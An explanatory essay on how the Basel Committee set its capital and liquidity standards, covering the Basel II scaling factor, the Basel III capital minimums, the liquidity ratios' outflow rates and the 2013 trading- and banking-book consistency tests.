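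The regulators accepted that such results would be worrying if they came from rules already in force. They pointed out, however, that banks had answered on a best-efforts basis, before the rules were final and without meaningful checks by supervisors. That is a fair excuse for the banks, but it also means that one of the main sources of evidence for calibrating Basel II was unchecked figures from unfinished models.

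### The fifth study and the decision to keep 1.06

The Committee collected data for its promised review between October and December 2005. The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)*, published on 16 June 2006, covers 382 banks in 32 countries. The United States did not take part, but the Committee added limited data from the 26 institutions in the American study. The last row below uses the method each bank was most likely to adopt.

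| Change in minimum required capital | G10, Group 1 | G10, Group 2 | Outside the G10 and Europe, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | +1.7% | –1.3% | +38.2% |
| Foundation | –1.3% | –12.3% | +11.4% |
| Advanced | –7.1% | –26.7% | –1.0% |
| Most likely method | –6.8% | –11.3% | +19.5% |

The group of banks that supplied data varied by method, so comparing the rows is a poor guide to the incentive. Among G10 Group 1 banks that supplied data for both methods being compared, the foundation version required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach, and the advanced version required 5.1% less than the foundation version. The incentive was therefore in place, although these comparisons are less reliable because many banks had put less work into the figures for methods they did not plan to use.

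Large G10 banks would need 6.8% less total capital than under the old rules, and 10.6% less Tier 1 capital, even with the 1.06 factor included. Returning their total requirement to its old level would have taken a factor of about 1.14 (1.06/0.932). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the factor does not apply to operational risk and some other items.

National supervisors reported that the data had improved much since QIS 3. But banks still had trouble estimating losses in a downturn. Only 22 of the 56 large G10 banks outside the United States could provide a usable estimate from their own models of operational risk.

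In 2004 the Committee had said that it was prepared to change the factor if the total missed its target. On 24 May 2006, it decided to keep 1.06, for several reasons (Basel Committee, 2006). Economic conditions had been better than during QIS 3, and this had affected the results by an amount that nobody could measure precisely. The data were still uncertain. The Committee also expected supervisors to ensure that banks kept a solid capital base throughout the economic cycle. Jaime Caruana, its chairman, said, "Mechanisms are in place to achieve this goal." He did not list them, but Basel II did allow supervisors to require more than the minimum.

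### Calm years and the old total

The first reason is stronger than it may look, because a requirement that responds to risk should fall in good times, and a factor that cancels the fall will make the requirement too high later. In the invented example, suppose the models give 800 in a bad year and 720 in a good one.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement from models, before scaling | 720 | 800 |
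| Other requirements | 152 | 152 |
| Total with a factor of 1.06 | 915 | 1,000 |
| Total with a factor of 1.18 | 1,000 | 1,094 |

If a committee calculated the factor using data from the good year, it would get 1.18. In the next recession, the banks would need 9% more capital than under the old rules. New capital is hardest to raise in a recession, so many would cut lending instead.

But the same argument counts against 1.06. The Committee derived that figure from QIS 3, when some countries were in a downturn. A factor set to match the old total in a poor year gives a lower total in every better year, so the average over the cycle is too low. In the example, the average of 915 and 1,000 is about 958, and keeping it at 1,000 would take a factor of about 1.12. The Committee could have aimed for such an average, but it would have needed data from a full cycle, which many banks did not have.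 Because the data were so uncertain, leaving the factor alone was defensible as a temporary choice. That choice was harder to reconcile with the stated target, and the Committee had never said how large a change "broadly" allowed.

Data from calm years can also understate some risks more than others, and a single multiplier cannot correct that. The largest falls in capital requirements in the American study were for home mortgages and home equity lines, and many institutions had estimated their losses from years without a serious downturn. Within a few years, American mortgage losses were at the centre of the financial crisis. A higher scaling factor would have raised requirements for every kind of loan by the same percentage, without correcting the especially low weights on mortgages.

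A more basic weakness is that the method can't show whether the old total was right. Impact studies supply M and F, but T is a policy choice. If the banks in the example needed 1,300 to be safe, the same data would give a factor of about 1.44. There was little reason to think Basel I's total was right, because critics had complained since the mid-1990s that its crude categories often failed to reflect risk.

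The members had to reach consensus, and keeping the familiar old total let them argue about how to measure risk without also arguing about how much capital the world's banks should have. The Committee also stressed that Basel II set only a minimum and that it expected banks to operate above it. These are reasonable grounds for starting from the old total, but they are not evidence that the minimum was high enough.

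The advanced version of Basel II became available only at the end of 2007, so the financial crisis was an imperfect test of the 1.06 factor. It was a better test of the old overall capital requirement, which Basel II had tried to preserve. The Committee raised its minimums in 2010 and removed the factor in the 2017 reforms. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report December 2017* (2017) found that those reforms would also bring no significant increase in overall requirements, this time compared with the higher post-crisis level.

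## The 2010 study and the Basel III capital minimums

After taxpayers had rescued banks in many countries, the Basel Committee could hardly aim for the same total capital as before. To set the 4.5% CET1 minimum and the 2.5% buffer, it used past losses and the cost of earlier crises to judge how much capital banks needed, and confidential data to measure how far short they were.

### What the banks reported

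In February 2010, the Committee issued instructions for an impact study of the reforms it had proposed the year before. The study covered liquidity as well as capital. According to the Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010), 263 banks from 23 of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions took part, including 94 Group 1 banks. The banks used their balance sheets from the end of 2009. The secretariat received the first results in May, and the Committee asked for more data in September because the proposals had changed.

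Many banks could not complete every part of the calculation, so the average ratios cover only 74 Group 1 banks and 133 Group 2 banks. The Committee warned that leaving out the others made the averages look too high.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio before deductions, with old RWA | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| CET1 ratio under the new rules | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Reduction in CET1 capital from deductions | 41.3% | 24.7% |
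| Increase in RWA | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Shortfall at 4.5% | €165 billion | €8 billion |
| Shortfall at 7% | €577 billion | €25 billion |
| Profits after tax in 2009 | €209 billion | €20 billion |

Deductions caused most of the fall in banks' capital ratios. Basel III makes banks subtract from common equity several assets that may be worth little in a crisis. The largest deduction was for goodwill, the amount a bank has paid for other companies above the value of their net assets, which reduced the common equity of Group 1 banks by 19%. Deferred tax assets, many of which are future tax savings that a bank can use only if it makes profits, reduced it by another 7%. Most countries had not previously applied such deductions to common equity itself.

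RWA rose mainly because of derivatives and trading. Stricter rules on the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay added 7.6% to the RWA of Group 1 banks, and new charges for trading added about as much again. On their own, the higher RWA would have lowered the average ratio from 11.1% to about 9%, while the deductions would have lowered it to about 6.5%. (The two effects don't combine to exactly 5.7%, because the figure for deductions covers 87 banks.)

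The minimum for common equity rose from 2% to 4.5%, but the increase was much larger than it looks because the old minimum was measured before deductions and the new one after them. The new rules also raised the average large bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) by 23%, so its ratio of 5.7% under those rules equals 7% of old RWA (5.7 × 1.23). Deductions took up about another 4.1% of old RWA. To reach 4.5% under the new rules, such a bank needed common equity of 5.5% of old RWA after deductions, or about 9.6% before them, compared with the old minimum of 2%.

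Large banks had a combined shortfall of €165 billion against a 4.5% minimum, even though their average ratio was above that level. In a hypothetical example, two banks each have risk-weighted assets of 1,000, and one has common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital of 80 while the other has 34. Their average ratio is 5.7%, but the weaker bank is 11 short of the minimum and can't use the other's surplus. Calculating the total shortfall therefore requires each bank's own figures.

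### The decision came before the published evidence

The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the Committee, took the final decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced them.

| Date in 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The secretariat receives the first results |
| 26 July | The governors agree on the definition of capital and the overall design |
| 18 August | Two studies of the economic effects appear |
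| 12 September | The governors set the 4.5% minimum and the 2.5% buffer |
| October | The Committee publishes its analysis of past losses |
| 16 December | The Committee publishes the final rules and the impact study |

The governors took account of the impact study in July, according to BIS's *The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision reach broad agreement* (2010). In September, BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) reported preliminary results without figures, stating that large banks would need "a significant amount of additional capital". The public learned the amount when the Basel Committee released the study on the same day as the final text of the rules.

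Outsiders had therefore commented on the proposals without knowing the size of the gap. For Basel II, the Committee had published several rounds of results while the rules could still change. In 2010, critics could use the results only to judge a decision the governors had already made.

Late publication also hid the effect of compromises. Mayer Brown's *Basel III Capital and Liquidity Reforms Modified but Remain Largely Intact* (2010) lists the governors' July changes to the definition of capital, the treatment of derivatives and the leverage ratio, among other things. Investment Executive reported that banks had lobbied for changes, and the Committee accepted that some deductions could have adverse consequences. It also dropped a proposal to multiply one of the charges on derivatives by five. The December figures are based on the revised rules, so readers can't tell how much capital the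 original proposals would have required or how much the banks gained from the changes.

The Committee could probably have published a preliminary total in August, alongside the economic studies, with suitable warnings. It had reasons to wait, because the data were provisional, the rules were still changing, and a large shortfall might have alarmed investors before they knew how long banks would have to close it. But the governors were relying on the same data, and a total for dozens of banks would not have exposed any one bank.

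### Setting the numbers from past losses

The Basel Committee working group on past losses, chaired by Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, first defined what the minimum and the buffer were for. The minimum should be enough capital for creditors to regard a bank as viable, and the buffer should be enough for the bank to get through a severe downturn and still be above the minimum. The group asked how much capital the banking system needed instead of adding up the effects of the new rules on individual banks, an approach it called "top-down".

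To estimate the minimum capital requirement, seven countries divided each bank's net income by its risk-weighted assets (RWA), usually for one year at a time, and found the loss that only 1% of the results exceeded. In the samples of large banks, this figure ranged from a loss of 8.66% of RWA to a profit of 0.89%. A profit means the sample contained hardly any bad years, and one country's data covered only 2005 to 2009. Excluding the figures that were profits, the median was a loss of about 5%.

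Those losses are percentages of old RWA, but the impact study allows a rough conversion to new RWA. If RWA rises by 23%, a loss of 5% of old RWA is about 4.1% of new RWA, which a 4.5% minimum just covers. Hirtle (2011), in *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?*, also concluded that 4.5% was consistent with such losses after accounting for the expected rise in RWA. The 8.66% loss converts to about 7%, enough to use up both the minimum and the buffer.

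A one-in-a-hundred loss is not a very demanding test, because the formula for internal models aims at one year in a thousand. The group could not estimate losses that rare because most samples had only 200 to 600 observations. The figures were probably also too low for other reasons. Government support had reduced some losses, and the data often missed the last losses of banks that failed. Bad spells can also last more than a year. In the one country with suitable data, losses over two years were 20% to 35% larger than losses over one. However, the new rules might make future losses smaller.

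For the buffer, the group examined 73 large banks in 14 countries from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Over the whole period, 53 made a pre-tax profit. The other 20 had a median loss of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets and a mean loss of 4.6%. In the more systemic crises, including the Nordic crises of the early 1990s and the Korean crisis of 1997, losses were typically 4% to 5%.

The 2.5% buffer was at the low end of this evidence. It equals about 3.1% of old RWA, enough to cover the median loss in the recent crisis but not a typical loss in a systemic one. A bank that started at 7% and lost 4.5% of old RWA would end up at about 3.3%, well below the minimum the buffer was meant to protect. The group also estimated that banks would have needed 7% to 12% of RWA to absorb their losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate. To supplement the fixed buffer, the governors let countries add up to 2.5%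 during credit booms and planned extra requirements for the most important banks.

### Weighing safer banks against costlier loans

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) examined effects on the whole economy. In the countries it covered, a banking crisis had occurred about once every 20 to 25 years, so the chance in any one year was 4% to 5%. The median estimate in earlier research was that a crisis costs a total of 63% of one year's output, spread over many years. Lowering the annual chance of a crisis by one percentage point is therefore worth about 0.63% of output every year.

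Higher capital also has a cost, because banks may charge more for loans. The study estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise lending rates by 0.13 percentage points and lower annual output by 0.09%. Raising capital from 7% to 8% would reduce the chance of a crisis enough to gain 0.96% of output, for a net benefit of 0.87%. Further increases bring smaller gains, because a bank already far from insolvency benefits less from extra protection.

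| Capital ratio (old definitions) | Net benefit if crises do no permanent damage | If damage is permanent but moderate | If damage is permanent and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20% | 0.87% | 2.32% |
| 10% | 0.33% | 1.71% | 4.70% |
| 11% | 0.31% | 1.87% | 5.23% |
| 13% | 0.21% | 1.96% | 5.73% |
| 15% | 0.08% | 1.92% | 5.90% |

The best ratio is therefore about 10% if economies recover fully from crises and 13% if they suffer moderate permanent damage. If the damage is large, the benefit is still rising at 15%, the highest ratio in the table. The link between capital and the chance of a crisis is the least certain step, and the Committee described it as very hard to pin down.

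These ratios can't be compared directly with the 7% that the governors chose, because they use the old RWA and leave out some of the new deductions. The impact study again allows a rough conversion. The missing deductions came to about 2% of old RWA for large banks, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 1.23 turns 10% into about 6.5%, and 13% into about 9%. The ratios also refer to the capital that banks hold, which is usually more than required, so a 7% requirement might well lead banks to hold 9%. The Committee said the study did not point to any particular number. The results are compatible with 7%, but they give no strong reason against a higher requirement.

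### What the confidential data added

The impact study made it possible to estimate how long banks would need to comply, which past losses and the cost of crises could not show. The large banks' shortfall of €577 billion was 2.8 times their 2009 profits. Before the crisis, these banks had typically kept a little under two-thirds of their profits and paid out the rest in dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. At that rate, they would have needed more than four years to make up the shortfall from profits alone, and longer if the banks with the biggest shortfalls had the smallest profits.

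The governors gave banks until January 2015 to reach 4.5% and until January 2019 to reach 7%. They also phased in the new deductions, from 20% in 2014 to 100% in 2018, according to the BIS timetable. The stated aim was to let banks comply through "reasonable earnings retention and capital raising".

Economic models alone would not have justified waiting until 2019. BIS's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimated that each extra percentage point of capital, phased in over four years, would lower output by at most about 0.19% before it recovered. Langton's *Benefits of increased capital and liquidity requirements for banks outweigh costs* (2010) reported that a two-year transition would lower output slightly more, but that going beyond four years would make little difference. The size of the banks' shortfall better explains the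 2019 deadline. Waiting also delayed a benefit, since banks are safer as soon as they have more capital.

### The case for much higher capital

Impact data could lead regulators to set a standard closer to what firms can already meet. An impact study measures how much more capital banks would need, but not how much everyone else would save from fewer crises. A regulator who sees the shortfall at each possible minimum may be tempted to stop raising the minimum once the shortfall becomes awkwardly large. Economists such as Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig wanted banks to have far more equity than Basel III required.

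The published results make it hard to tell whether this happened, because they give shortfalls only for the two levels the governors chose. An outsider can still work out a minimum shortfall for higher levels. Between 4.5% and 7%, each percentage point added an average of €165 billion to the large banks' shortfall. Above 7%, each point must add at least as much, because the banks already short need more capital and other banks also fall short. At 10%, the shortfall would have been at least €1.07 trillion, or about five years of profits at the 2009 level.

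A shortfall is not a cost in the way a loss is, because a bank that raises equity to fill it can use the money to lend or to repay debt. According to the Modigliani–Miller theorem, a firm's total funding cost does not depend on its mix of debt and equity, apart from taxes and other imperfections, because more equity makes both the debt and the shares safer. Anil Kashyap, Jeremy Stein and Samuel Hanson found in 2010 that the theorem described American banks quite well, as the Basel Committee noted in its cost-benefit study. They estimated that raising equity by 4% of a bank's total assets would increase its funding costs by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points in the long run.

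The usual reply is that, in the short run, a bank that has to close a large capital gap quickly may find few buyers for its shares and cut lending instead. Mario Draghi, who chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, called the costs manageable, "especially with the appropriate phase-in arrangements", in American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy*. The short-run problem is a good argument against a sudden increase, but a much weaker one against a higher final level with a long transition, which the governors could also have chosen.

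The evidence is mixed on whether impact data pulled the standard down. The 7% target was well above the 5.7% that large banks held on average, so the governors did not simply approve the status quo. But they set the buffer below the typical loss in a systemic crisis, and the cost-benefit study suggested that somewhat more capital would probably have been worthwhile.

### What happened afterwards

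The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) drew on data the Committee had collected from 377 banks since 2011, largely through its half-yearly monitoring. In a fixed group of banks, the average CET1 ratio rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. Most of the increase came from extra capital, not from cuts in lending or other assets.

To test whether the rules had caused the rise, the Committee compared banks that had low ratios when their country proposed its version of the rules with banks that had high ones. For each percentage point lower a bank's ratio was at the start, it rose by an extra 0.18 points over the next five years. This suggests that the rules had some effect, although a few weak banks might have caught up anyway. The extra rise is also small compared with the general rise of 6 points. The method treats a rise common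 to all banks as a background trend, so it can't show how much of the general rise the rules caused.

The same comparison showed no reliable difference in loan growth between banks with low and high CET1 ratios. But when the Committee dated the reform from its own announcement instead of the national proposals, banks with lower ratios increased their lending significantly more slowly. The Committee suggested that banks had started to adjust early, in which case the main test understates the effect. Total lending still grew in most countries, and stronger banks may have taken on some of the customers that weaker ones turned away. A comparison between banks can't show whether total lending would have grown faster without the reforms.

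The results on funding costs partly support the economists who wanted more capital. The cost of debt fell more at banks that started with lower CET1 ratios, by about 0.06 percentage points after three years for each percentage point of difference in the starting ratio. The cost of equity showed no significant difference. Only about 70 banks had the market data needed for these tests.

The data also begin in 2011, after the Committee had announced the rules, so it could not compare banks before and after the announcement. Most of the tests stop in 2019, after years of steady growth and low interest rates. The Committee had no detailed data on loan rates or collateral, so it could not tell whether borrowers paid more. Its earlier work on the pandemic found that banks with more capital increased their lending more, but the result was statistically significant in only some of the tests.

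By 2021 the average bank in the fixed group had a capital ratio nearly twice the 7% that had seemed distant in 2010, partly because some banks also had to meet surcharges and national requirements. A shortfall measured just after a crisis was evidently a poor guide to how much capital banks could build over a decade. But banks built this capital in mostly favourable conditions, and the evaluation did not test whether a higher minimum would have been better.

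## Setting the liquidity ratios

A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its depositors want their money back faster than it can find cash. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2013) reports that many adequately capitalised banks ran into this kind of trouble early in the crisis that began in 2007. The 2010 study therefore also covered two new liquidity ratios. To set them, the Committee had to decide how bad a run a bank should be able to survive.

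### How the ratios work

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) must normally be at least 100%:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

High-quality liquid assets are cash, central bank reserves and securities that a bank can sell quickly at little or no loss, such as most government bonds. They count only if the bank has not pledged them to someone else. The stress scenario combines trouble at the bank with trouble across the market. Depositors and lenders withdraw part of their money, the bank's credit rating falls by up to three notches, and customers draw on their credit lines. To quantify this scenario, the Committee sets an outflow rate for each kind of funding, which is the share of that funding a bank must assume it will lose within 30 days.

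The invented bank with assets of 1,000 has debts of 934, and its only liquid assets are 200 in government bonds. The table shows its LCR under two rates for uninsured company deposits, with everything else unchanged. The Committee used 75% in its 2010 version of the rule and uses 40% now.

| Funding | Amount | Outflow, company rate 40% | Outflow, company rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable retail deposits (5%) | 300 | 15 | 15 |
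| Other retail deposits (10%) | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Uninsured company deposits | 300 | 120 | 225 |
| Long-term debt (0%) | 134 | 0 | 0 |
| Total outflow | 934 | 155 | 260 |
| Minus expected loan repayments | | 15 | 15 |
| Net outflow | | 140 | 245 |
| LCR | | 143% | 82% |

The bank has the same assets and depositors in both columns. At 40%, it has 60 more in liquid assets than it needs. At 75%, it is 45 short and would have to replace some loans with government bonds or find funding that stays longer.

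The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) compares a bank's stable funding with the amount its assets require over a one-year horizon. Each source of funding is weighted by how likely it is to stay, and each asset by how much stable funding it needs. With illustrative weights of 50% and 85%, company deposits of 300 would supply 150 of stable funding, while corporate loans of 400 would require 340. The LCR is meant to help a bank survive a month of financial stress, while the NSFR discourages it from funding long-term loans with money that can leave quickly.

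### The shortfalls in 2010

On average, large banks would have failed both tests at the end of 2009, as the Basel Committee found in its impact study.

| | LCR | NSFR |
|---|---|---|
| Average, Group 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Average, Group 2 | 98% | 103% |
| Banks with enough data | 169 | 166 |
| Share of these at 100% or more | 46% | 43% |
| Combined shortfall | €1.73 trillion | €2.89 trillion |

The LCR shortfall was about three times the capital shortfall at 7%, but a bank could close it without raising money from shareholders. It could buy liquid assets, borrow for longer or cut back the activities most exposed to a run. The two liquidity shortfalls can't be added together, because a bank that borrows for longer may improve both ratios. The Committee also noticed a weakness in the data. Countries might have read the liquidity instructions differently, and some differences remained after it clarified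 the instructions.

The results depended heavily on the assumed rates. Company deposits made up 15.9% of the large banks' gross outflows, and expected inflows offset 22.2% of those outflows. If all company deposits had carried the 75% rate, lowering it to 40% would have raised the large banks' average LCR from 83% to about 92%. The real effect would have been smaller because some company deposits already had lower rates.

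An average of 83% could therefore mean that banks had too few liquid assets or that the assumed run was too severe. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it measured banks against a stress whose severity the Committee had already chosen. To find out how much money leaves in a real run, someone has to study withdrawals from banks that have suffered one. Collecting balance sheets for the end of 2009 from more banks would not provide that information.

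Even so, the Committee let the results influence how severe a stress it assumed. Its December 2009 proposal set minimum outflow rates of 7.5% for stable retail deposits and 15% for less stable ones. In July 2010 the governors lowered these to 5% and 10%, according to the announcement reprinted by ForexLive. The Committee later said it had revised both ratios after further analysis, comments from the industry and the first results of the study. It wanted a scenario that was "severe, yet not worst-case". ForexLive also reported that the main concerns about the NSFR were its calibration and its effect on banks that rely on retail deposits compared with those that borrow in wholesale markets.

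Regulators have good reasons to examine the cost of a stress test before adopting it. If most large banks need more liquid assets at the same time, they may all cut lending together. But the number of banks that would fail the test is not evidence of how fast depositors withdraw their money. As with capital, the Committee could have limited the cost by allowing a longer transition instead of assuming a milder stress. Readers would then have known how much of the final number reflected risk and how much reflected cost.

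### The 2013 revision

Banks criticised the December 2010 LCR as too strict, and the Committee announced in 2011 that it would revisit the rule, according to Mondaq's *Liquidity coverage ratio new Basel measurement published*. The governors approved a new version on 6 January 2013. These are the main reductions in BIS's *Complete set of agreed changes*. The rates for company deposits exclude "operational" deposits, which companies need to keep at a particular bank for services such as payments.

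| Assumed outflow in 30 days | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain fully insured retail deposits | 5% | 3% |
| Fully insured company deposits | 40% | 20% |
| Other company deposits | 75% | 40% |
| Unused liquidity facilities for companies | 100% | 30% |
| Unused facilities for other banks | 100% | 40% |
| Maturing secured loans from central banks | 25% | 0% |

A few changes went the other way, such as new outflows for some risks on derivatives.

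The Committee also let banks count more kinds of assets as liquid. Banks could count corporate bonds rated from A+ down to BBB– and certain shares at half their value, and certain securities backed by home mortgages at three-quarters. Together, these could make up at most 15% of a bank's liquid assets. If the invented bank held 60 in eligible shares instead of corporate loans, its liquid assets would rise by 30 and its LCR would go from 143% to 164%.

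Finally, the minimum would start at 60% in January 2015 and rise by 10 percentage points a year to 100% in January 2019. Even at the old 75% rate for company deposits, the invented bank's ratio of 82% would have been enough until the end of 2017. The governors confirmed that banks could fall below the minimum in a crisis, because liquid assets are of little use if a bank is never allowed to spend them.

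The announcement, BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard* (2013), justified the new rates as better reflecting "actual experience in times of stress". Neither the announcement nor the list of changes identifies the banks or crises behind that experience, or gives the share of deposits withdrawn, so readers can't tell whether 40% is an average, a bad case or a compromise. For the capital minimums, the Committee had published losses by country, so outsiders could argue about whether 4.5% followed from them.

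The difference matters because runs are very uneven. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine of ten banks under stress each lose 20% of their company deposits and the tenth loses 90%. A rate of 40% is well above the average of 27%, but it covers less than half of the tenth bank's withdrawals. Government guarantees and rescues also calmed depositors in 2008, so observed withdrawals may be lower than they would have been without that support.

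The Basel Committee clearly considered cost in 2013. It said it was phasing in the standard because of the effects on credit and economic growth, and because some banking systems were under strain. Mervyn King, who chaired the governors' group, promised that the standard would "in no way hinder" banks in financing a recovery. Caiger-Smith reported in *Banks cheer as Basel waters down LCR plans* that bank shares surged. Investors evidently expected the new version to cost banks less, but that doesn't make it wrong. The industry may have been right that 75% was too high for a typical bank.

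The Committee acknowledged in the standard that its assumptions might not capture every period of stress, and let supervisors require banks to hold more liquidity. In its 2022 evaluation, the Committee found that banks with larger LCR shortfalls had raised their ratios more than others, which suggests the rule changed what banks did. But the evaluation covered mostly calm years, so it offered little evidence on whether the assumed run was severe enough.

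### The runs of March 2023

Two banks provided that evidence in March 2023. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that mainly served technology companies and their investors, had withdrawn or asked to withdraw 85% of its deposits over two days when regulators closed it. Credit Suisse, a Swiss G-SIB, lost 25% of its deposits in seven days. Both figures come from the Committee's progress report of October 2024, as cited in FinTech Global's *PRA consults on modernising UK bank liquidity rules* (2026) and RegTech Analyst's *UK banks face new stress tests under PRA liquidity plan*.

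| | Share of deposits leaving | Period |
|---|---|---|
| LCR rate, stable retail deposits | 5% | 30 days |
| LCR rate, uninsured company deposits | 40% | 30 days |
| LCR average for the invented bank | 19% | 30 days |
| Credit Suisse | 25% | 7 days |
| SVB | 85% | 2 days |

Credit Suisse was subject to the full LCR. SVB was not, because American rules exempted banks of its size that borrowed little in short-term wholesale markets. Its collapse therefore doesn't show what would have happened to a bank that complied with the LCR. It is still evidence about the outflow rates, since these are supposed to describe how depositors behave under stress. SVB's 85% was higher even than the 75% for company deposits that the Committee had abandoned in 2013. (Most deposits from financial firms have a rate of 100%, so the average rate for SVB would have depended on how many of its depositors were investment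 funds.)

The invented bank has deposits of 800 and an LCR of 143%. A run like the one on Credit Suisse would take 200 from it in a week, equal to all its government bonds. A run like SVB's would take 680. Every bank in the Committee's latest monitoring sample has an LCR above 100%, but this shows only that each could survive the run the Committee assumed.

The LCR also adds up outflows over the whole 30 days, so a bank gets the same ratio whether the money leaves evenly or on the first morning. The Basel Committee separately expects banks to watch for cash-flow gaps within the month. A bank also needs time to sell its liquid assets or borrow against them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, SVB could not turn its government bonds into cash quickly enough to pay its depositors.

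That doesn't mean the Committee should calibrate the LCR to SVB. To survive an 85% run without help, the invented bank would need liquid assets of 680, leaving at most 320 for loans instead of the present 800. The governors' aim in 2013 was more modest. They wanted to stop central banks from becoming the "lender of first resort" and to give the authorities time to act. In the fastest runs, a central bank can lend against assets that the bank can't sell in time. The argument against requiring banks to cover a whole run themselves is weaker for a run like Credit Suisse's. Holding enough liquid assets to cover an outflow of 25% of deposits would be demanding but would still let a bank make plenty of loans.

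The Committee could at least publish banks' total liquidity shortfall at several possible outflow rates. Banks already report their deposits by category, so the secretariat could recalculate the LCR at each rate without asking for new data. The totals would not show which rate is right, but outsiders could see how much extra protection the Committee had decided was too expensive.

After the runs, the Committee began reviewing the design of both ratios, although *Basel Committee reviewing design of liquidity ratios* reported that it might leave the assumptions alone. Its later announcements concern narrower changes. In November 2025 it agreed to a targeted review of the NSFR rules in areas where several countries had departed from the standard in similar ways, according to Japan's financial regulator, the FSA (2025). In May 2026 it agreed to consider updating its 2008 principles on how banks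 should manage liquidity (Basel Committee, 2026). In November 2026 it decided to consult the public on targeted revisions, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026). Those principles guide banks and supervisors but do not set the LCR's outflow rates.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also decided not to revise the two ratios, partly because higher outflow rates could be costly for banks and the economy, according to Deloitte's *The PRA's proposal for modernising the liquidity framework*. It instead proposed changes to Pillar 2, which Addleshaw Goddard says include a seven-day stress scenario and tests of whether a bank can turn its most liquid assets into cash. This seems a sensible response to the speed of the 2023 runs, and it leaves the international minimum unchanged.

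American regulators may make the LCR easier to meet. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* that the rule was expected to include the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. If the invented bank could count 50 of borrowing capacity secured on its mortgages, its LCR would rise from 143% to 179%. The bank would have a reason to prepare the paperwork for emergency borrowing, which would help in a fast run, but it would own no more liquid assets than before.

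## Identical-portfolio tests, the market risk rules and the 72.5% floor

In the 2004 American study, institutions assigned different amounts of capital to the same loans, but the regulators published no figures for the gap. In 2013, the Basel Committee measured such gaps by giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios and asking each to run its own models on them. Because the portfolios were identical, differences in the results could come only from the models, supervisors' adjustments to them, or mistakes. The Committee ran separate tests for the trading book, which holds the securities and derivatives that a bank trades, and the banking book, which consists mainly of loans.

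### The trading-book tests

At the time, capital requirements for trading depended mainly on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. A bank estimated VaR from past market movements, and its supervisor multiplied the result by at least 3. Suppose two banks hold the same shares. One uses data from the past year, which was calm, and gets a VaR of 4. The other uses data from four years that include a crash and gets 6. With a multiplier of 3, they need capital of 12 and 18, although both have followed the rules.

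Fifteen banks took part in the first test, which used 26 fairly simple portfolios. Supervisors can set a higher multiplier for an individual bank but rarely disclose it. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation between banks' results for a diversified portfolio to the multipliers alone.

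The Committee repeated the exercise in June 2013 with 17 banks from nine countries and 35 portfolios. Ten of the banks also received seven portfolios of complex credit products. The figures below are for the broadest portfolio, which combined simple and complex positions, and come from the Committee's December report on the trading book, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013).

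| Capital required for the same portfolio | Actual multipliers | All multipliers set to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €6.3 million | €6.3 million |
| Average | €14.3 million | €13.4 million |
| Highest | €19.7 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation, as a share of the average | 26% | 30% |

One bank would have needed three times as much capital as another for the same positions. In the first test, setting every multiplier to 3 had narrowed the spread from 31% of the average to 23%. This time it widened the spread, so supervisors must have tended to set higher multipliers for banks whose models gave low results, which partly corrected for those models.

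Much of the variation came from choices that the rules allowed. When the analysts recalculated VaR using the same length of data and statistical method for every bank, about a third of the variation disappeared. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that banks had calculated for the same positions on past days. Banks also disagreed about diversification, the extent to which gains on some positions offset losses on others. The VaR of the combined positions was 60% lower than the sum of the separate VaRs at one extreme and 87% lower at the other.

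### The banking-book test

Lending matters more than trading for total capital. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), its July report on the banking book, attributed 77% of the variation in RWA between banks to credit risk and only 11% to market risk. Using supervisors' data on more than 100 banks, the Committee concluded that up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights reflected real differences in risk, such as how much each bank lent to governments, companies and households. It then used a hypothetical portfolio to examine part of the remaining variation.

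Thirty-two banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank reported its estimated probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had a real exposure. Banks using the advanced approach also reported loss given default. Limiting the answers to real exposures made banks more likely to report the estimates they used in practice.

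The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were, and especially about how much a lender would lose after a default (the loss given default). For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' estimates of this loss spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. If two banks expect the same default rate but one estimates a loss of 20% and the other 50%, the second needs two and a half times as much capital for the same loan.

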